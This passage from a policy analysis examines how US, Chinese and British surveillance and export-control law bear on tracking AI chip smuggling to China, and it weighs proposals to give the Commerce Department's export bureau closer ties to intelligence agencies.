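Outsiders can't check these claims because TIME's account doesn't name the companies or the attackers, and the details of the $20,000 attack are redacted. One visit is weak evidence for a conclusion about every leading site. A former OpenAI researcher told the brothers about two weaknesses that could let a foreign state steal model weights, one of which had gone unfixed for months. OpenAI replied that the claims appeared outdated.

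The claim that many critical datacentre components come mostly or only from China is easier to test, because analysts can compare import records with manufacturers' output. The Harrises predicted that China would quietly delay deliveries of generators and transformers. Longer delivery times would be weak evidence of this, because the datacentre boom also causes them. A Chinese-made transformer may give China influence over repairs without giving access to the data in the building. A networked power or cooling controller could more plausibly provide that access, but its country of origin doesn't show that anyone has tampered with it.

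The general risk of theft is credible. Greg Allen, then at the think tank CSIS, told TIME that criminal gangs had already broken into Nvidia and that China's intelligence services were far more capable. But copying a model's abilities may not require a break-in. Anthropic says three Chinese AI companies sent its Claude models more than 16 million prompts to help train their own, according to Mint.

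### Chinese law on intelligence and data

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep what they learn of it secret. Chinese officials deny that this obliges companies to spy abroad. The wording is ambiguous, but a Chinese chip buyer would find it hard to refuse a request from the ministry. Lawyers for Liren Lai, who pleaded guilty in a US case about recruiting spies in the navy, wrote that someone in his position "is not free to tell the MSS no". The claim served their client's interests, but the law makes it plausible.

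The Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to cooperate when state security officers seek data for national security purposes. The Chinese government could therefore ask Alibaba or ByteDance which chips they own and what they rent abroad. It can probably get a much better count of the chips in China than the US government can, though companies may hide smuggled chips from their own government too.

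American agencies can also compel companies to hand over data, sometimes in secret, but the companies can challenge many of these demands in independent courts. Chinese companies have no comparable protection against the ministry.

Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. BIS has enforcement agents, so a cautious Chinese company would probably seek approval before answering its questions. This could make H200 exports difficult to verify, because the buyer often knows best who uses the chips remotely. BIS also needs the cooperation of China's commerce ministry to inspect the buyer's datacentre.

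China widened its definition of espionage in 2023 to cover more kinds of documents and data related to national security. The ministry has also stepped up raids on foreign consultancies, according to *Un protejat al lui Xi Jinping pune în mișcare mașinăria de spionaj*, a Romanian summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report. Under the November rule, a Malaysian datacentre is expected to find out who ultimately owns its customers. A private investigator who traces that ownership into China may risk arrest.

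Chips that reported their own location would avoid some of these obstacles, and American politicians have called for them. Thubron's *Nvidia says no backdoors, kill switches, or spyware in its chips* reports that China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in 2025 over suspected tracking and remote-shutdown features in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches. The summons suggests that Chinese regulators would treat a location check as foreign surveillance, even on legally imported chips.

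## What US law lets agencies collect, tested on five targets

The Chinese government can probably order any company in China to disclose which chips it has. An American agency first has to establish where the information is, whether it concerns an American, and why the agency wants it. For example, if a company sells 500 servers, different laws apply to an email about the sale, the invoice, and a satellite picture of the building where the servers end up.

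### The main authorities

Executive Order 12333, issued by President Reagan in 1981, is still the general charter for US intelligence. It covers most collection outside the United States, such as intercepting a communications link in Asia or paying a source in a Malaysian warehouse. Such collection needs no court approval if the target is a foreigner. The order gives more protection to US persons, who include citizens, permanent residents and companies incorporated in the United States. Inside the United States, agencies must use "the least intrusive collection techniques feasible".

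The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) governs wiretapping and similar surveillance on American soil. Under Title I, a special court that sits in secret must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. Congress added Section 702 in 2008 to cover surveillance of foreigners abroad who use American phone, email or cloud companies. The government submits certifications to the court that identify categories of intelligence and set rules for choosing targets and handling the results (Holland & Knight, 2026). The court approves the categories and rules but not each target. Section 702 had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

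The National Security Act gives the CIA "no police, subpoena, or law enforcement powers". A CIA officer may ask an Nvidia engineer what he saw on a trip to Shenzhen, but the engineer can refuse to answer. The FBI and BIS can compel people to produce evidence.

### Section 702 after its lapse

Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. Congress extended it to 30 April, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026). A second extension added another 45 days. The House had also voted 235 to 191 to renew it until 2029, but attached an unrelated ban on a government digital currency. The Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking up the bill, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. All of FISA's Title VII, which includes Section 702, lapsed on 12 June.

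Collection continues under existing court orders, which remain valid until 17 March 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that agencies would then generally need a separate Title I order for each target. This could be a serious loss for intelligence on chip smuggling. A reseller working for a Chinese ministry may qualify as an agent of a foreign power, but one who smuggles only for profit probably doesn't. The NSA could still intercept the for-profit smuggler's messages outside the United States under Executive Order 12333, if it could access them there.

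Some telecommunications companies had warned that they might stop cooperating if the law lapsed. The Congressional Research Service notes that the companies' legal duties and protection from lawsuits continue under existing directives, and that the court can punish a company that disobeys its orders. The court reached a similar conclusion in 2008 about an earlier surveillance law that had expired. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, but he wanted the law renewed promptly so that companies would not start refusing to cooperate.

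In June, two Republican committee chairmen asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill any gap. Such an order would be legally weak if it authorised wiretaps inside the United States, because FISA is, by its own terms, the exclusive means of conducting that surveillance.

Congress was still negotiating the annual defence bill at the start of December, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. Supporters of Section 702 hope to attach its renewal to the bill. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and more than 25 other groups object that this would deny Congress a proper debate and a separate vote on requiring warrants. The foundation had argued in June that Section 702 should lapse if Congress would not require warrants. But the lapse also ended Section 704's requirement for a court order to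 target an American abroad. Executive Order 12333 still requires the Attorney General, but not a judge, to find probable cause that the American is an agent of a foreign power.

### A foreign reseller's messages to an American

Suppose a reseller in Kuala Lumpur emails an American employee of a server maker about an order that may be going to China. Under Section 702, the NSA can target the reseller if he is a foreigner whom it reasonably believes to be abroad and the intelligence it seeks falls within an approved certification. It can't target the American, or target the reseller as a pretext for reading the American's email. NSA staff make this decision without a judge's approval, and the Justice Department reviews it afterwards.

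Certifications are classified, so it is unclear whether one would cover an ordinary chip reseller. Defense One (2026) gives foreign hackers who attack American infrastructure as an example of what a certification might cover, and officials have acknowledged a certification on weapons proliferation. The government could easily justify including a reseller who supplies a Chinese military laboratory. Including one who supplies a video app would be harder to justify, although the government could argue that the app's chips may later help the military.

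The Electronic Privacy Information Center objects that agencies now use Section 702 well beyond its original purpose of counterterrorism, including for drugs and cybersecurity, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Divided Over Renewal of U.S. Surveillance Program as Deadline Nears* (2026). Using it against chip smuggling would extend it further. The law supports this use, because FISA's definition of foreign intelligence has always included information about foreign powers that bears on national security. The government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702 (Michigan Public, 2026). This suggests that the programme is widely useful, but doesn't show that it reveals much about chips.

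Once the NSA has targeted the reseller, it also collects the American's side of the conversation. This is called incidental collection, and it is lawful even if the American has done nothing suspicious. If the two use an app with end-to-end encryption, the provider can hand over account details and connection records but can't read the messages.

The NSA then has to mask the American's name in its reports, for example by writing "a US person". It must also mask the server maker's name if the company is incorporated in the United States. It generally doesn't have to mask the name of the company's Singapore subsidiary, because a company incorporated abroad is not a US person even when Americans own it. FISA allows agencies to include a name if it is "necessary to understand foreign intelligence information or assess its importance", or to pass on evidence of a crime.

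An official who receives a masked report can ask the agency that wrote it for the name. Under 2018 guidance from the Director of National Intelligence, the official must explain why they need the name, and the head of that agency or a delegate decides. No judge takes part. In 2017 the NSA's director said that 20 people there, including himself, could approve requests. A CNN report on the unmasking of Jensen Huang, republished by Kahawatungu, says requests usually have to come from a very senior official. The agencies argue that an official may be about to meet the person in the report and need to know it. The risk is that officials will use unmasking to learn about a political opponent or a company they are negotiating with.

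The NSA can pass evidence of smuggling to the FBI or BIS. *Executive Order 14086* (2022) limits what the NSA may share about the reseller, even though he is a foreigner. It may share his personal information only if agencies could share the same type of information about an American, such as foreign intelligence or signs of a crime. An official who shares it within the government must reasonably believe that the recipient will protect it and needs to know it.

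Prosecutors need the Attorney General's advance approval to use the intercept in a criminal case, and they must notify the defendant. If the American is the defendant, the case must also relate to national security or certain serious crimes, unless the FBI obtained a court order first. A case about sending restricted chips to China would probably meet this test, but notifying the defendant could reveal that the NSA was reading the reseller's email.

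The main dispute in Congress is whether the FBI should need a warrant to search the collected messages for the American's name. It doesn't need one now. Civil-liberties groups want agencies to get one, arguing that the American has constitutional rights and was never a lawful target. Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel, told Congress in January that agencies shouldn't need separate permission to use information "we already collected for intelligence purposes", according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026).

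Baker's argument is most convincing early in an inquiry, when investigators may not know whether the server maker's employee is a smuggler or someone the smuggler has deceived, and would often lack the evidence for a warrant. It is much less convincing once they suspect the employee, because they would need a warrant to read that person's email directly. The number of warrant applications might be manageable, since the FBI reported 7,413 searches for Americans' data in 2025, which was 34 per cent more than the 5,518 in 2024 but far fewer than the 119,383 in 2022.

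### A US chipmaker's sales records

BIS can find out what Nvidia has sold to a Malaysian company from Nvidia's own records, without intercepting anything. Exporters have to keep transaction records for five years, and the Export Control Reform Act lets BIS demand or subpoena them. No judge has to approve the demand in advance, though BIS would need a court to enforce a subpoena that a company ignored. Prosecutors can also get the records through a grand jury, a panel of citizens that examines evidence before charges are brought. The NSA and CIA can't compel Nvidia to hand over its sales records, but the company can generally volunteer them.

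The FBI can also seek business records through the foreign intelligence court, but only from certain businesses, such as hotels, storage companies and "common carriers", which transport goods for the public. Congress let a broader version of this power lapse in 2020. The FBI could not use the current version against a chipmaker. It might use it to get a freight company's records of a server shipment, if it had specific facts suggesting that the person the records concern was a foreign power or its agent.

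Who can use the records depends on how investigators obtained them. Grand jury evidence is secret. Prosecutors can share foreign intelligence in it with intelligence officials, but they generally can't give it to BIS officials for an administrative penalty or an Entity List decision. BIS can therefore end up with less evidence after a criminal investigation than if it had demanded the records itself.

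The Export Control Reform Act keeps licence applications and decisions confidential unless the Commerce Secretary decides that releasing them is in the national interest. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for officials to disclose business secrets "to any extent not authorized by law". These laws mainly prevent disclosure outside the government. Federal agencies that learn something relevant to export enforcement are supposed to tell the agencies responsible for it, unless this would endanger their sources and methods. This exception gives the NSA or CIA a good deal of discretion to withhold information.

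It is less clear how freely BIS may pass a company's records to intelligence analysts who want to count China's chips rather than pursue a violation. *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement With Intelligence* (Chung, 2025) acknowledges that companies may fear spy agencies will misuse their data, and suggests keeping companies' compliance reports separate from the agencies' intelligence work. This would reassure exporters but could deny analysts the most accurate sales figures available.

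Bank records are another source of information on the same trade. Under the Bank Secrecy Act, banks must report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more to the Treasury's FinCEN bureau and can't tell the customer. FinCEN can share the reports with investigators and intelligence agencies. The main financial privacy law protects individuals and small partnerships but not corporations, so a server maker can't use it to stop a bank from disclosing its records. The chipmaker doesn't have to file these reports because it isn't a financial institution. A bank may notice that a new company in Singapore has paid $50 million for electronics, but it usually can't determine which chips the company bought or where they went.

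### A US cloud company's customer list

An American cloud company has less freedom to help the government than a chipmaker does. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 applies to companies that offer the public "computer storage or processing services", which fairly describes renting out AI chips. It forbids them to give customer records to the government voluntarily, so a cloud company can't send BIS a list of its Chinese customers simply because it wants to help. The few exceptions include cases where the customer consents, where someone is in danger of death or serious injury, or where the company needs to protect its own rights or property.

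The government can compel disclosure in several ways:

| Demand | Who approves it | What it can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | A prosecutor using a grand jury, or an agency with subpoena powers | A customer's name, address, payment method, network addresses and connection times |
| National security letter | A senior FBI official | Name, address, length of service and some billing records |
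| Court order | A judge, on "specific and articulable facts" | Other records, such as detailed usage logs |
| Warrant | A judge, on probable cause | Stored content, such as training data or model weights |

The FBI can use a national security letter only in an investigation of terrorism or foreign spying. It could ask about a customer it suspected of working for Chinese intelligence, but not about one it suspected only of an export violation. In an export case, a subpoena would show who was paying for the chips, and the usage logs could show whether the customer had passed the threshold in BIS's November rule.

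A 2018 amendment requires cloud companies to hand over records even when the records are stored abroad. US investigators can therefore get an American company's records from its datacentre in Malaysia. They can't compel a Malaysian company operating there in the same way unless it does enough business in the United States for an American court to have jurisdiction.

Most of these powers work best when investigators can already name the customer. A demand for a list of customers with a parent company in China might survive a challenge, but a demand for the whole customer list would be easier to attack as too broad. The ban on voluntary disclosure might not apply to a company that leases an entire building of chips to one tenant, because it is unclear whether that counts as offering a service to "the public".

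Section 702 wouldn't provide the customer list either. The NSA could use it to collect a foreign customer's communications from the cloud company, but would have to choose that customer first. A Chinese developer's Delaware subsidiary can't be a target, because a company incorporated in the US is a US person unless a foreign government directs and controls it.

Agencies may be able to buy customer records that they would otherwise need a subpoena or a judge's approval to get. The Stored Communications Act allows a provider to disclose such records, though not the content of messages, "to any person other than a governmental entity". A data broker can buy them and sell them to the government. In December 2023 the NSA told Senator Ron Wyden that it bought internet traffic records, including some for communications entirely within the United States. These records show which network addresses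 exchanged data. They might show that an address in Beijing had sent hundreds of gigabytes to a datacentre in Virginia, but not how many chips the sender was renting.

The civil-liberties groups that oppose attaching Section 702 to the defence bill also want Congress to close this "data broker loophole". Agencies argue that they should be able to buy what any advertiser or foreign government can buy. That is reasonable for a business directory, but much less so for records that Congress has forbidden the provider to give the government directly. In practice, cloud companies have commercial reasons to keep their customer lists secret, so a broker would probably have only fragments of them.

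### A datacentre on American soil

Suppose a US company controlled by Chinese investors is running a large datacentre in Virginia. BIS has little authority over chips that never leave the country, so officials would have to rely on other laws to find out what is inside.

Anyone, including the FBI, can buy a commercial satellite picture of the building. Intelligence agencies face stricter rules when they use their own satellites. Executive Order 12333 allows them to keep pictures from "overhead reconnaissance not directed at specific United States persons", but a picture taken to examine one American company's datacentre is directed at a specific US person. The agency would then need another legal basis, such as a lawful counterintelligence investigation, and would have to explain in writing how it will use the images.

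In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled in *Dow Chemical v. United States* that environmental officials didn't need a warrant to photograph a chemical plant from a plane. The Court warned that using equipment "not generally available to the public, such as satellite technology" might require one. Companies now sell satellite images sharp enough to count cooling fans, so the warning probably no longer applies to images of that quality. It could still apply to much sharper images from a secret satellite.

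The law on thermal images of datacentres is less clear, and the Supreme Court has not settled it. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Court required a warrant to point a thermal camera at a house, partly because the public did not commonly use such devices. A datacentre has less legal privacy than a home, and a British company already sells thermal satellite images, so investigators would probably win a dispute over commercial images.

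The FBI could subpoena electricity records from the utility. The Energy Information Administration can also require companies to report their energy use, but its attempt to do this with cryptocurrency miners failed. In early 2024 it used an emergency procedure to start a mandatory survey of their power consumption without the usual public comment. An industry group and a mining company sued, and within weeks the agency agreed to stop the survey and destroy the answers it had received. If the agency collects data under a promise to use it only for statistics, it can't give one company's answers to BIS or prosecutors.

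Environmental regulators issue the generator permits that satellite analysts already use, and can demand records and inspect equipment under the Clean Air Act. An inspector who happened to see racks of chips could mention them to another agency, but using a pollution inspection as an excuse to count chips would invite a legal challenge.

The simplest route would be to require the owner to report the chips. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a law for mobilising industry, to demand the location and total computing power of very large clusters. The threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second:

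10²⁰ ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 50,500 H100s, in 8-bit operations

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Even if it were still in force, it would miss most sites, including many large enough to see from space. Critics also questioned whether a law about defence production could justify routine reporting by AI companies. No court ruled on this, so it is uncertain whether a future president could require all large datacentres to report regularly.

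American datacentres may also have to help the NSA spy on foreigners. In 2024 Congress extended Section 702 to "any other service provider who has access to equipment" that carries or stores communications. The *New York Times* reported that the change followed a secret court dispute over a datacentre. Wyden and other critics said the wording could force many kinds of ordinary business to help the NSA. The Justice Department said it would use the change only for the kind of provider in the court case. That promise isn't in the law, and a bill in Congress would narrow the definition. Section 702 lets the NSA collect foreign targets' communications but does not let it inspect the chips.

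### A foreign chipmaker's trade secrets

SMIC treats its yields (the share of chips that work) as a trade secret, and they are one of the biggest unknowns in any estimate of Huawei's output. The NSA may want them for the same reason analysts want to know how many missiles a factory can make, but an American competitor would want them too.

Chung, a former intelligence officer, argues that this overlap has made the agencies "overly risk-averse". He says a long-standing ban on corporate espionage "that could inadvertently benefit some companies" discourages them from committing resources to export controls. He doesn't name the ban's source, but the clearest current version is in the 2022 White House order on signals intelligence. The order allows agencies to collect foreign companies' secrets only to protect the national security of the United States or its allies, not to give American firms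 or industries a commercial "competitive advantage".

The test is therefore the purpose of the collection. The order doesn't forbid the NSA from intercepting SMIC's yield data to estimate how many chips the Chinese military could get, even if BIS then tightens a rule in a way that happens to help Nvidia. Chung's phrase "inadvertently benefit" describes a stricter ban than the order contains. If NSA lawyers treat every possible benefit to an American company as a violation, they are being more cautious than the order requires.

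But the order gives them other reasons for caution. Its list of 12 legitimate objectives doesn't include export enforcement or economic competition. The NSA would have to use a broader objective, such as understanding a foreign government's capabilities or "protecting against foreign military capabilities and activities". This is easy if SMIC makes chips for the military but harder if it makes them for a chatbot. Sanctions evasion is on the list, but only when it relates to another objective. The president can add objectives and keep them secret if publishing them would endanger national security, so outsiders can't be sure the list is complete.

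The rules are stricter for bulk collection, in which an agency gathers data without choosing particular targets. The order allows agencies to use this data for only six purposes, and assessing a foreign government's or military's capabilities is not one of them. An analyst probably couldn't search bulk data just to estimate SMIC's output, but could search it for signs of Chinese espionage or weapons proliferation and might come across the company's yields that way.

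Even targeted collection has to serve an approved intelligence priority, and the agency must consider less intrusive sources first. If public estimates of Huawei's output were good enough, the agency would be expected to use them. But they differ severalfold, so it could reasonably argue that it needs the intercept. The agency doesn't need a court order to target SMIC outside the United States.

President Obama's 2014 directive was more helpful to export enforcement. Its version of the ban had a footnote stating that purposes such as "identifying trade or sanctions violations" did not count as seeking a competitive advantage. The 2022 order replaced that section and omitted the footnote. The main text still allows the same work when it protects national security, but a cautious lawyer no longer has an explicit statement to cite.

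The NSA could give the yield figure to BIS to help it set a threshold, or tell the FBI if the intercept revealed an American supplier breaking the law. Giving SMIC's yields to Nvidia would be much riskier, because they would mainly help Nvidia compete, but a warning that a particular distributor smuggles chips could be justified as enforcement. The hardest cases involve policies meant to serve both national security and commercial advantage, because the order doesn't explain how to separate the two. US officials often defend export controls as a way to preserve America's technological lead, and the government now takes a share of Nvidia's sales to China.

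The text therefore supports some caution about which companies the NSA targets and who sees the results, but not a general reluctance to study foreign chipmakers. The order also applies only to signals intelligence, so the CIA has to follow other rules and policies if it recruits an SMIC engineer. Chung asks policymakers for clearer guidance, and restoring the 2014 footnote would provide some of it without new legislation.

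### Consent to end-use checks

US law can authorise a BIS official to visit a datacentre in Malaysia, but it can't require Malaysia to let the official in. Under international law, a state needs another state's consent to carry out enforcement work there. Exporters can make inspection a condition of sale, which binds the buyer but not the buyer's government.

China has agreed to checks only through its Ministry of Commerce, under a 2004 understanding with the United States. BIS asks for a visit and the ministry arranges it, so the buyer may have plenty of time to prepare. The ministry can also delay the visit. In October 2022 BIS announced that it would start to put a company on its Unverified List, which makes exports to the company more difficult, if a government prevented a check for 60 days. After another 60 days, BIS would move towards putting the company on the Entity List. That December,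 BIS removed about 25 Chinese companies from the Unverified List after the ministry helped complete their checks, which suggests that the threat worked.

A check that China arranges in advance reveals little about chips the buyer has hidden elsewhere. It also doesn't show who uses the visible chips remotely, unless the buyer provides its records. Without consent, the United States has to rely on satellites, intercepts or informants.

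### How British law differs

The result would differ for several of these targets under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016. To intercept the reseller's messages, an agency would generally need a warrant issued by a minister and approved by a judicial commissioner. Ministers can issue warrants to protect Britain's economic well-being, but only "so far as those interests are also relevant to the interests of national security", and only if the information concerns people outside the British Islands. The Act thus makes economic intelligence an explicit purpose, whereas under the American order agencies have to justify it under another purpose.

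The act protects people based more on their location than their nationality. An agency usually needs a further warrant to read the bulk-collected messages of someone in Britain, even if that person is foreign. Section 702 protects Americans from being targeted wherever they are, but the FBI can search for their messages without a warrant.

British agencies also need authorisation to keep and examine large sets of personal data, including sets they have bought. A list of corporate cloud customers might fall outside this rule if it contained little information about individuals.

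The biggest difference for a smuggling case is that British prosecutors generally can't use intercepted messages as evidence. The reseller's emails could lead investigators to an invoice, but a jury wouldn't see the emails themselves.

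## Joining the export control bureau to the intelligence agencies

US law lets the intelligence agencies tell BIS much of what they learn about foreign chip smugglers, but it doesn't require them to look for smugglers, and it doesn't ensure that anyone at BIS can use the results. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan proposed closer cooperation between BIS and the agencies. Chung published a detailed design for this cooperation that September.

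The plan gives little detail on how this would work. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Calls for New Chip Equipment Controls, Creative Enforcement* (2025) quotes the main passages. The plan recommends that Commerce and the intelligence community monitor AI technology to "ensure full coverage of possible countries or regions where chips are being diverted". BIS should then do more end-use monitoring where the risk of diversion is high, "especially where there is not a Bureau of Industry and Security Export Control Officer".

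### How intelligence reaches BIS

BIS gets most of its intelligence as one-off reports, according to Chung. They arrive by email, in briefing books or over the phone, often after someone has broken the rules. For example, a CIA analyst might write about a Malaysian reseller because an official asked about it that week, and BIS might get a copy. Nobody would necessarily keep watching the reseller afterwards.

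BIS has an Information Triage Unit, which reviews classified and public information about foreign buyers. Chung says the government underuses it. If the unit works mainly from licence applications, it would also miss smugglers.

The government also has an Export Enforcement Coordination Center, which is supposed to improve enforcement across agencies. Chung says it mostly does "deconfliction", checking that two agencies aren't unknowingly investigating the same company. This can stop an FBI raid from ruining another agency's surveillance, but it doesn't find new smugglers. Prosecutors bring intelligence staff into teams for particular cases, but those teams are temporary.

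### Money, staff and secure rooms

BIS is small for an agency that regulates exports to the whole world. Kessler gave Congress the enforcement figures below in July (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026), and the total budget comes from *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026).

| | 2026 fiscal year | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Total BIS budget | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
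| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

Congress may not provide all of this. The administration asked for $303 million for 2026, and Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025) reports that House appropriators put the full amount in their bill, but BIS received $235 million. BIS has still expanded abroad. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reported that it had 12 overseas export control officers in June 2025.

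Officers abroad carry out many of the end-use checks. If each officer made two checks a week for 45 weeks a year, 25 officers would make 2,250 checks and 65 would make 5,850. Those checks would have to cover every kind of controlled item, from machine tools to aircraft parts, and AI servers need repeat visits.

Kessler told Congress that his enforcement staff had "more cases and leads than they can handle". This is a problem for any plan to send BIS more intelligence, because intelligence produces more leads. The intelligence would help most if it showed BIS which leads to drop. The 2027 request also includes 290 more agents to pursue cases and 57 more analysts, according to Mondaq's *More guards, no guides*.

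Lutnick has argued that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). This is plausible, since BIS's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and a single settlement with the equipment maker Applied Materials came to $252 million. But large fines come from established companies that can afford them. A shell company can close once it has shipped its servers, so a bureau that judged its agents by fines might neglect smugglers.

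BIS also has too few places to read secret material. Officials can read the most sensitive intelligence only in shielded rooms, usually on separate classified networks. Chung says BIS needs more of both, though he gives no numbers. The *BIS FY2025 Congressional Budget Submission* (2024) listed a cut to a planned secure room for the office that screens foreign technology in American supply chains. In his 2026 testimony, Kessler asked for agents and engineers but didn't mention secure rooms, classified networks or the intelligence agencies.

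### Ten analysts at BIS

Chung proposes starting with about ten people from the CIA, the NSA, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Treasury's intelligence office. They would work alongside BIS enforcement staff. He says the agencies could arrange this by written agreement, without a new law or budget, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence could lend secure rooms and computers. A revived coordination centre could house the group, with teams to choose targets and vet buyers. It would also work with the Commerce Department centre that tests AI models.

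The group's main job would be to map smuggling networks continuously. The case of ALX Solutions, a California company, shows how this could help. The House Select Committee on the CCP reports that prosecutors charged two people with using the company to send at least 21 shipments of chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia. The payments allegedly came from companies in Hong Kong and China, not from the stated customers. BIS could see the export filings, the Treasury might have had bank reports, and the NSA might have had messages about the final buyer. Analysts who could see all of these might have flagged the scheme after the third shipment. But BIS and the Treasury might have caught it without secret intelligence, by comparing export filings with bank reports.

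Detecting another diversion earlier would have required foreign help. According to the House Select Committee, Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, ordered nearly three million processor dies from TSMC as if they were for its own products, then diverted them to Huawei. Researchers discovered this in October 2024 from the dies inside Huawei's chips. An analyst with access to TSMC's order book might have asked much earlier why Sophgo needed so many dies.

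Ten analysts could not follow every suspicious company. Martijn Rasser of Datenna, which sells data on Chinese technology, told The Washington Times (2024) that Datenna tracked 500,000 Chinese entities with possible military links. US government lists had about 800 Chinese names, and Rasser thought officials should concentrate on about 2,000. Even then, each of the ten analysts would have 200 entities, and roughly one working day a year to spend on each entity. Chung acknowledges that his pilot wouldn't solve the problem of scale.

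He also wants BIS to act earlier on the group's findings, for example by adding more companies with Chinese government links to its Unverified List before a shipment goes missing. The analysts could also play the part of Chinese buyers and look for ways around a draft rule before BIS publishes it.

Exporters would also get some of the intelligence, after officials had removed anything that could expose a source. Chung suggests warning them about typical shell-company names, transit hubs and buying patterns. He compares this with the US release of intelligence about Russia's plans before it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The comparison is weak in one respect because Russia could not easily hide an army once Washington had described it, while a smuggler can register a new company name in an afternoon. Warnings about things that are harder to change, such as a mismatch between a buyer's business and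 its order, would stay useful for longer. In one alleged scheme, a Florida estate agency called Janford Realtor bought Nvidia chips with $3.89 million wired from China. Even if the agency had used a different name, a seller could reasonably have asked why it needed AI chips.

Chung would also widen intelligence sharing on AI beyond the Five Eyes, the alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. He would add the Netherlands and Japan, which make chipmaking equipment, and Taiwan and South Korea, which make chips and memory. He thinks these governments may share more through quiet intelligence channels than in public, where they risk a political or economic backlash. But all four countries have companies with valuable customers in China, so their governments may hesitate to give those companies' order books to an American agency.

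Finally, Chung wants export enforcement to have a clear place in the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, the list that guides what the agencies collect. An NSA manager with too few linguists has little reason to assign one to chip resellers if the subject ranks low. The list is classified, so outsiders can't tell whether the subject's ranking has changed.

### The Treasury after 2001

Chung's model is the US Treasury, which built its own ability to find and disrupt terrorist financing after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2004 it set up the Office of Terrorism and Financial Intelligence, which included a new member of the intelligence community. Terrorist financiers and chip smugglers both use shell companies and middlemen, and in both cases private firms see the transactions before the government does.

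But the Treasury had much better data. Soon after the attacks, it used subpoenas to get records from SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment messages between most of the world's large banks. No equivalent exists for servers. Nvidia's sales records and the monthly reports under BIS's November 2026 rule cover part of the trade, but nobody keeps a common record of what happens after the first resale.

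The Treasury can also freeze money that is still in a bank, but BIS can't recover a server that has reached Shenzhen. BIS therefore needs to know about the buyer before the goods leave, and a report that arrives a month late may be useless.

Ten borrowed analysts would also be a much smaller change than the Treasury made. Making Commerce the 19th member of the intelligence community would be closer. The Washington Times said people in Washington were already debating that idea in 2024, and Congress had asked the intelligence agencies to assess whether to give Commerce more support. Membership could give Commerce its own analysts and a stronger claim on secure facilities, but it might make exporters warier of the department. The new office would also have trouble recruiting. Beth Sanner, a former CIA analyst, said "we literally do not have the talent pool" of people who understand business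 deals.

### Objections to a joint unit

Better intelligence won't help if Commerce doesn't want to act on it. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reported that Trump had approved action against suspected diversion three times. Hindustan Times' *Howard Lutnick stalled Trump's Nvidia chip crackdown on China despite repeated orders* dates the approvals to May, August and 5 November 2026, and says Lutnick warned that tighter restrictions could start a trade war. Commerce denied that the Treasury Secretary had confronted Lutnick but did not immediately comment on the other claims. If the account is right, the delay over Megaspeed had little to do with a shortage of intelligence.

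Chung blames such delays on Commerce having to promote American exports as well as restrict them. He argues that intelligence would let BIS target companies with proven links to the Chinese military or security services, which trade officials would find easier to accept. That could settle arguments over which companies are guilty, but officials could still disagree about whether stopping one is worth a trade war. Other departments also vote on the committee that adds companies to the Entity List, and a majority is enough to add one. But Commerce chairs the committee and BIS has to publish the listing, so a reluctant Commerce Secretary can still slow it down.

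Companies may also stop volunteering information if they think spies will read it. Chung suggests keeping compliance reports separate from intelligence work, though this would defeat part of the joint unit's purpose. Chung also suggests that inspectors general could check that nobody misuses the data. The Treasury had a similar problem after newspapers revealed in 2006 that it had access to SWIFT data. European objections led to a formal agreement that limited American access.

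The loss for BIS may be smaller than it seems. Even sellers who distrust BIS now have to question foreign datacentres as a condition of shipping to them. The House Select Committee thinks many exporters already check too little, because the law caps civil penalties at a level they can tolerate. Voluntary tips would be harder to replace. An employee who notices an odd order may be less willing to report it to BIS if the report might end up in an NSA database.

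BIS can use classified reports to justify adding a company to the Entity List, and the company may have to request removal without seeing them. It may be unable to correct a simple mistake, such as being confused with another company whose Chinese name looks the same in English. Courts can be sceptical of the government's evidence. In 2021 a federal judge found the Pentagon's evidence against the phone maker Xiaomi too thin and blocked it from restricting investment in the company as a "Communist Chinese military company". Those restrictions came under a different law, and Entity List decisions are harder to challenge in court.

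In a criminal trial, the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 lets a judge approve an unclassified summary in place of a secret document, provided the defendant can still make a proper defence. Otherwise the government may have to drop the evidence or even the charge. Putting intelligence analysts in the same office as investigators could make this problem worse, because defence lawyers might argue that the analysts belong to the prosecution team. If a judge agreed, prosecutors might have to search the analysts' files for anything that helps the defendant. The unit would therefore need to record clearly who passed on a tip and who worked on the case afterwards.

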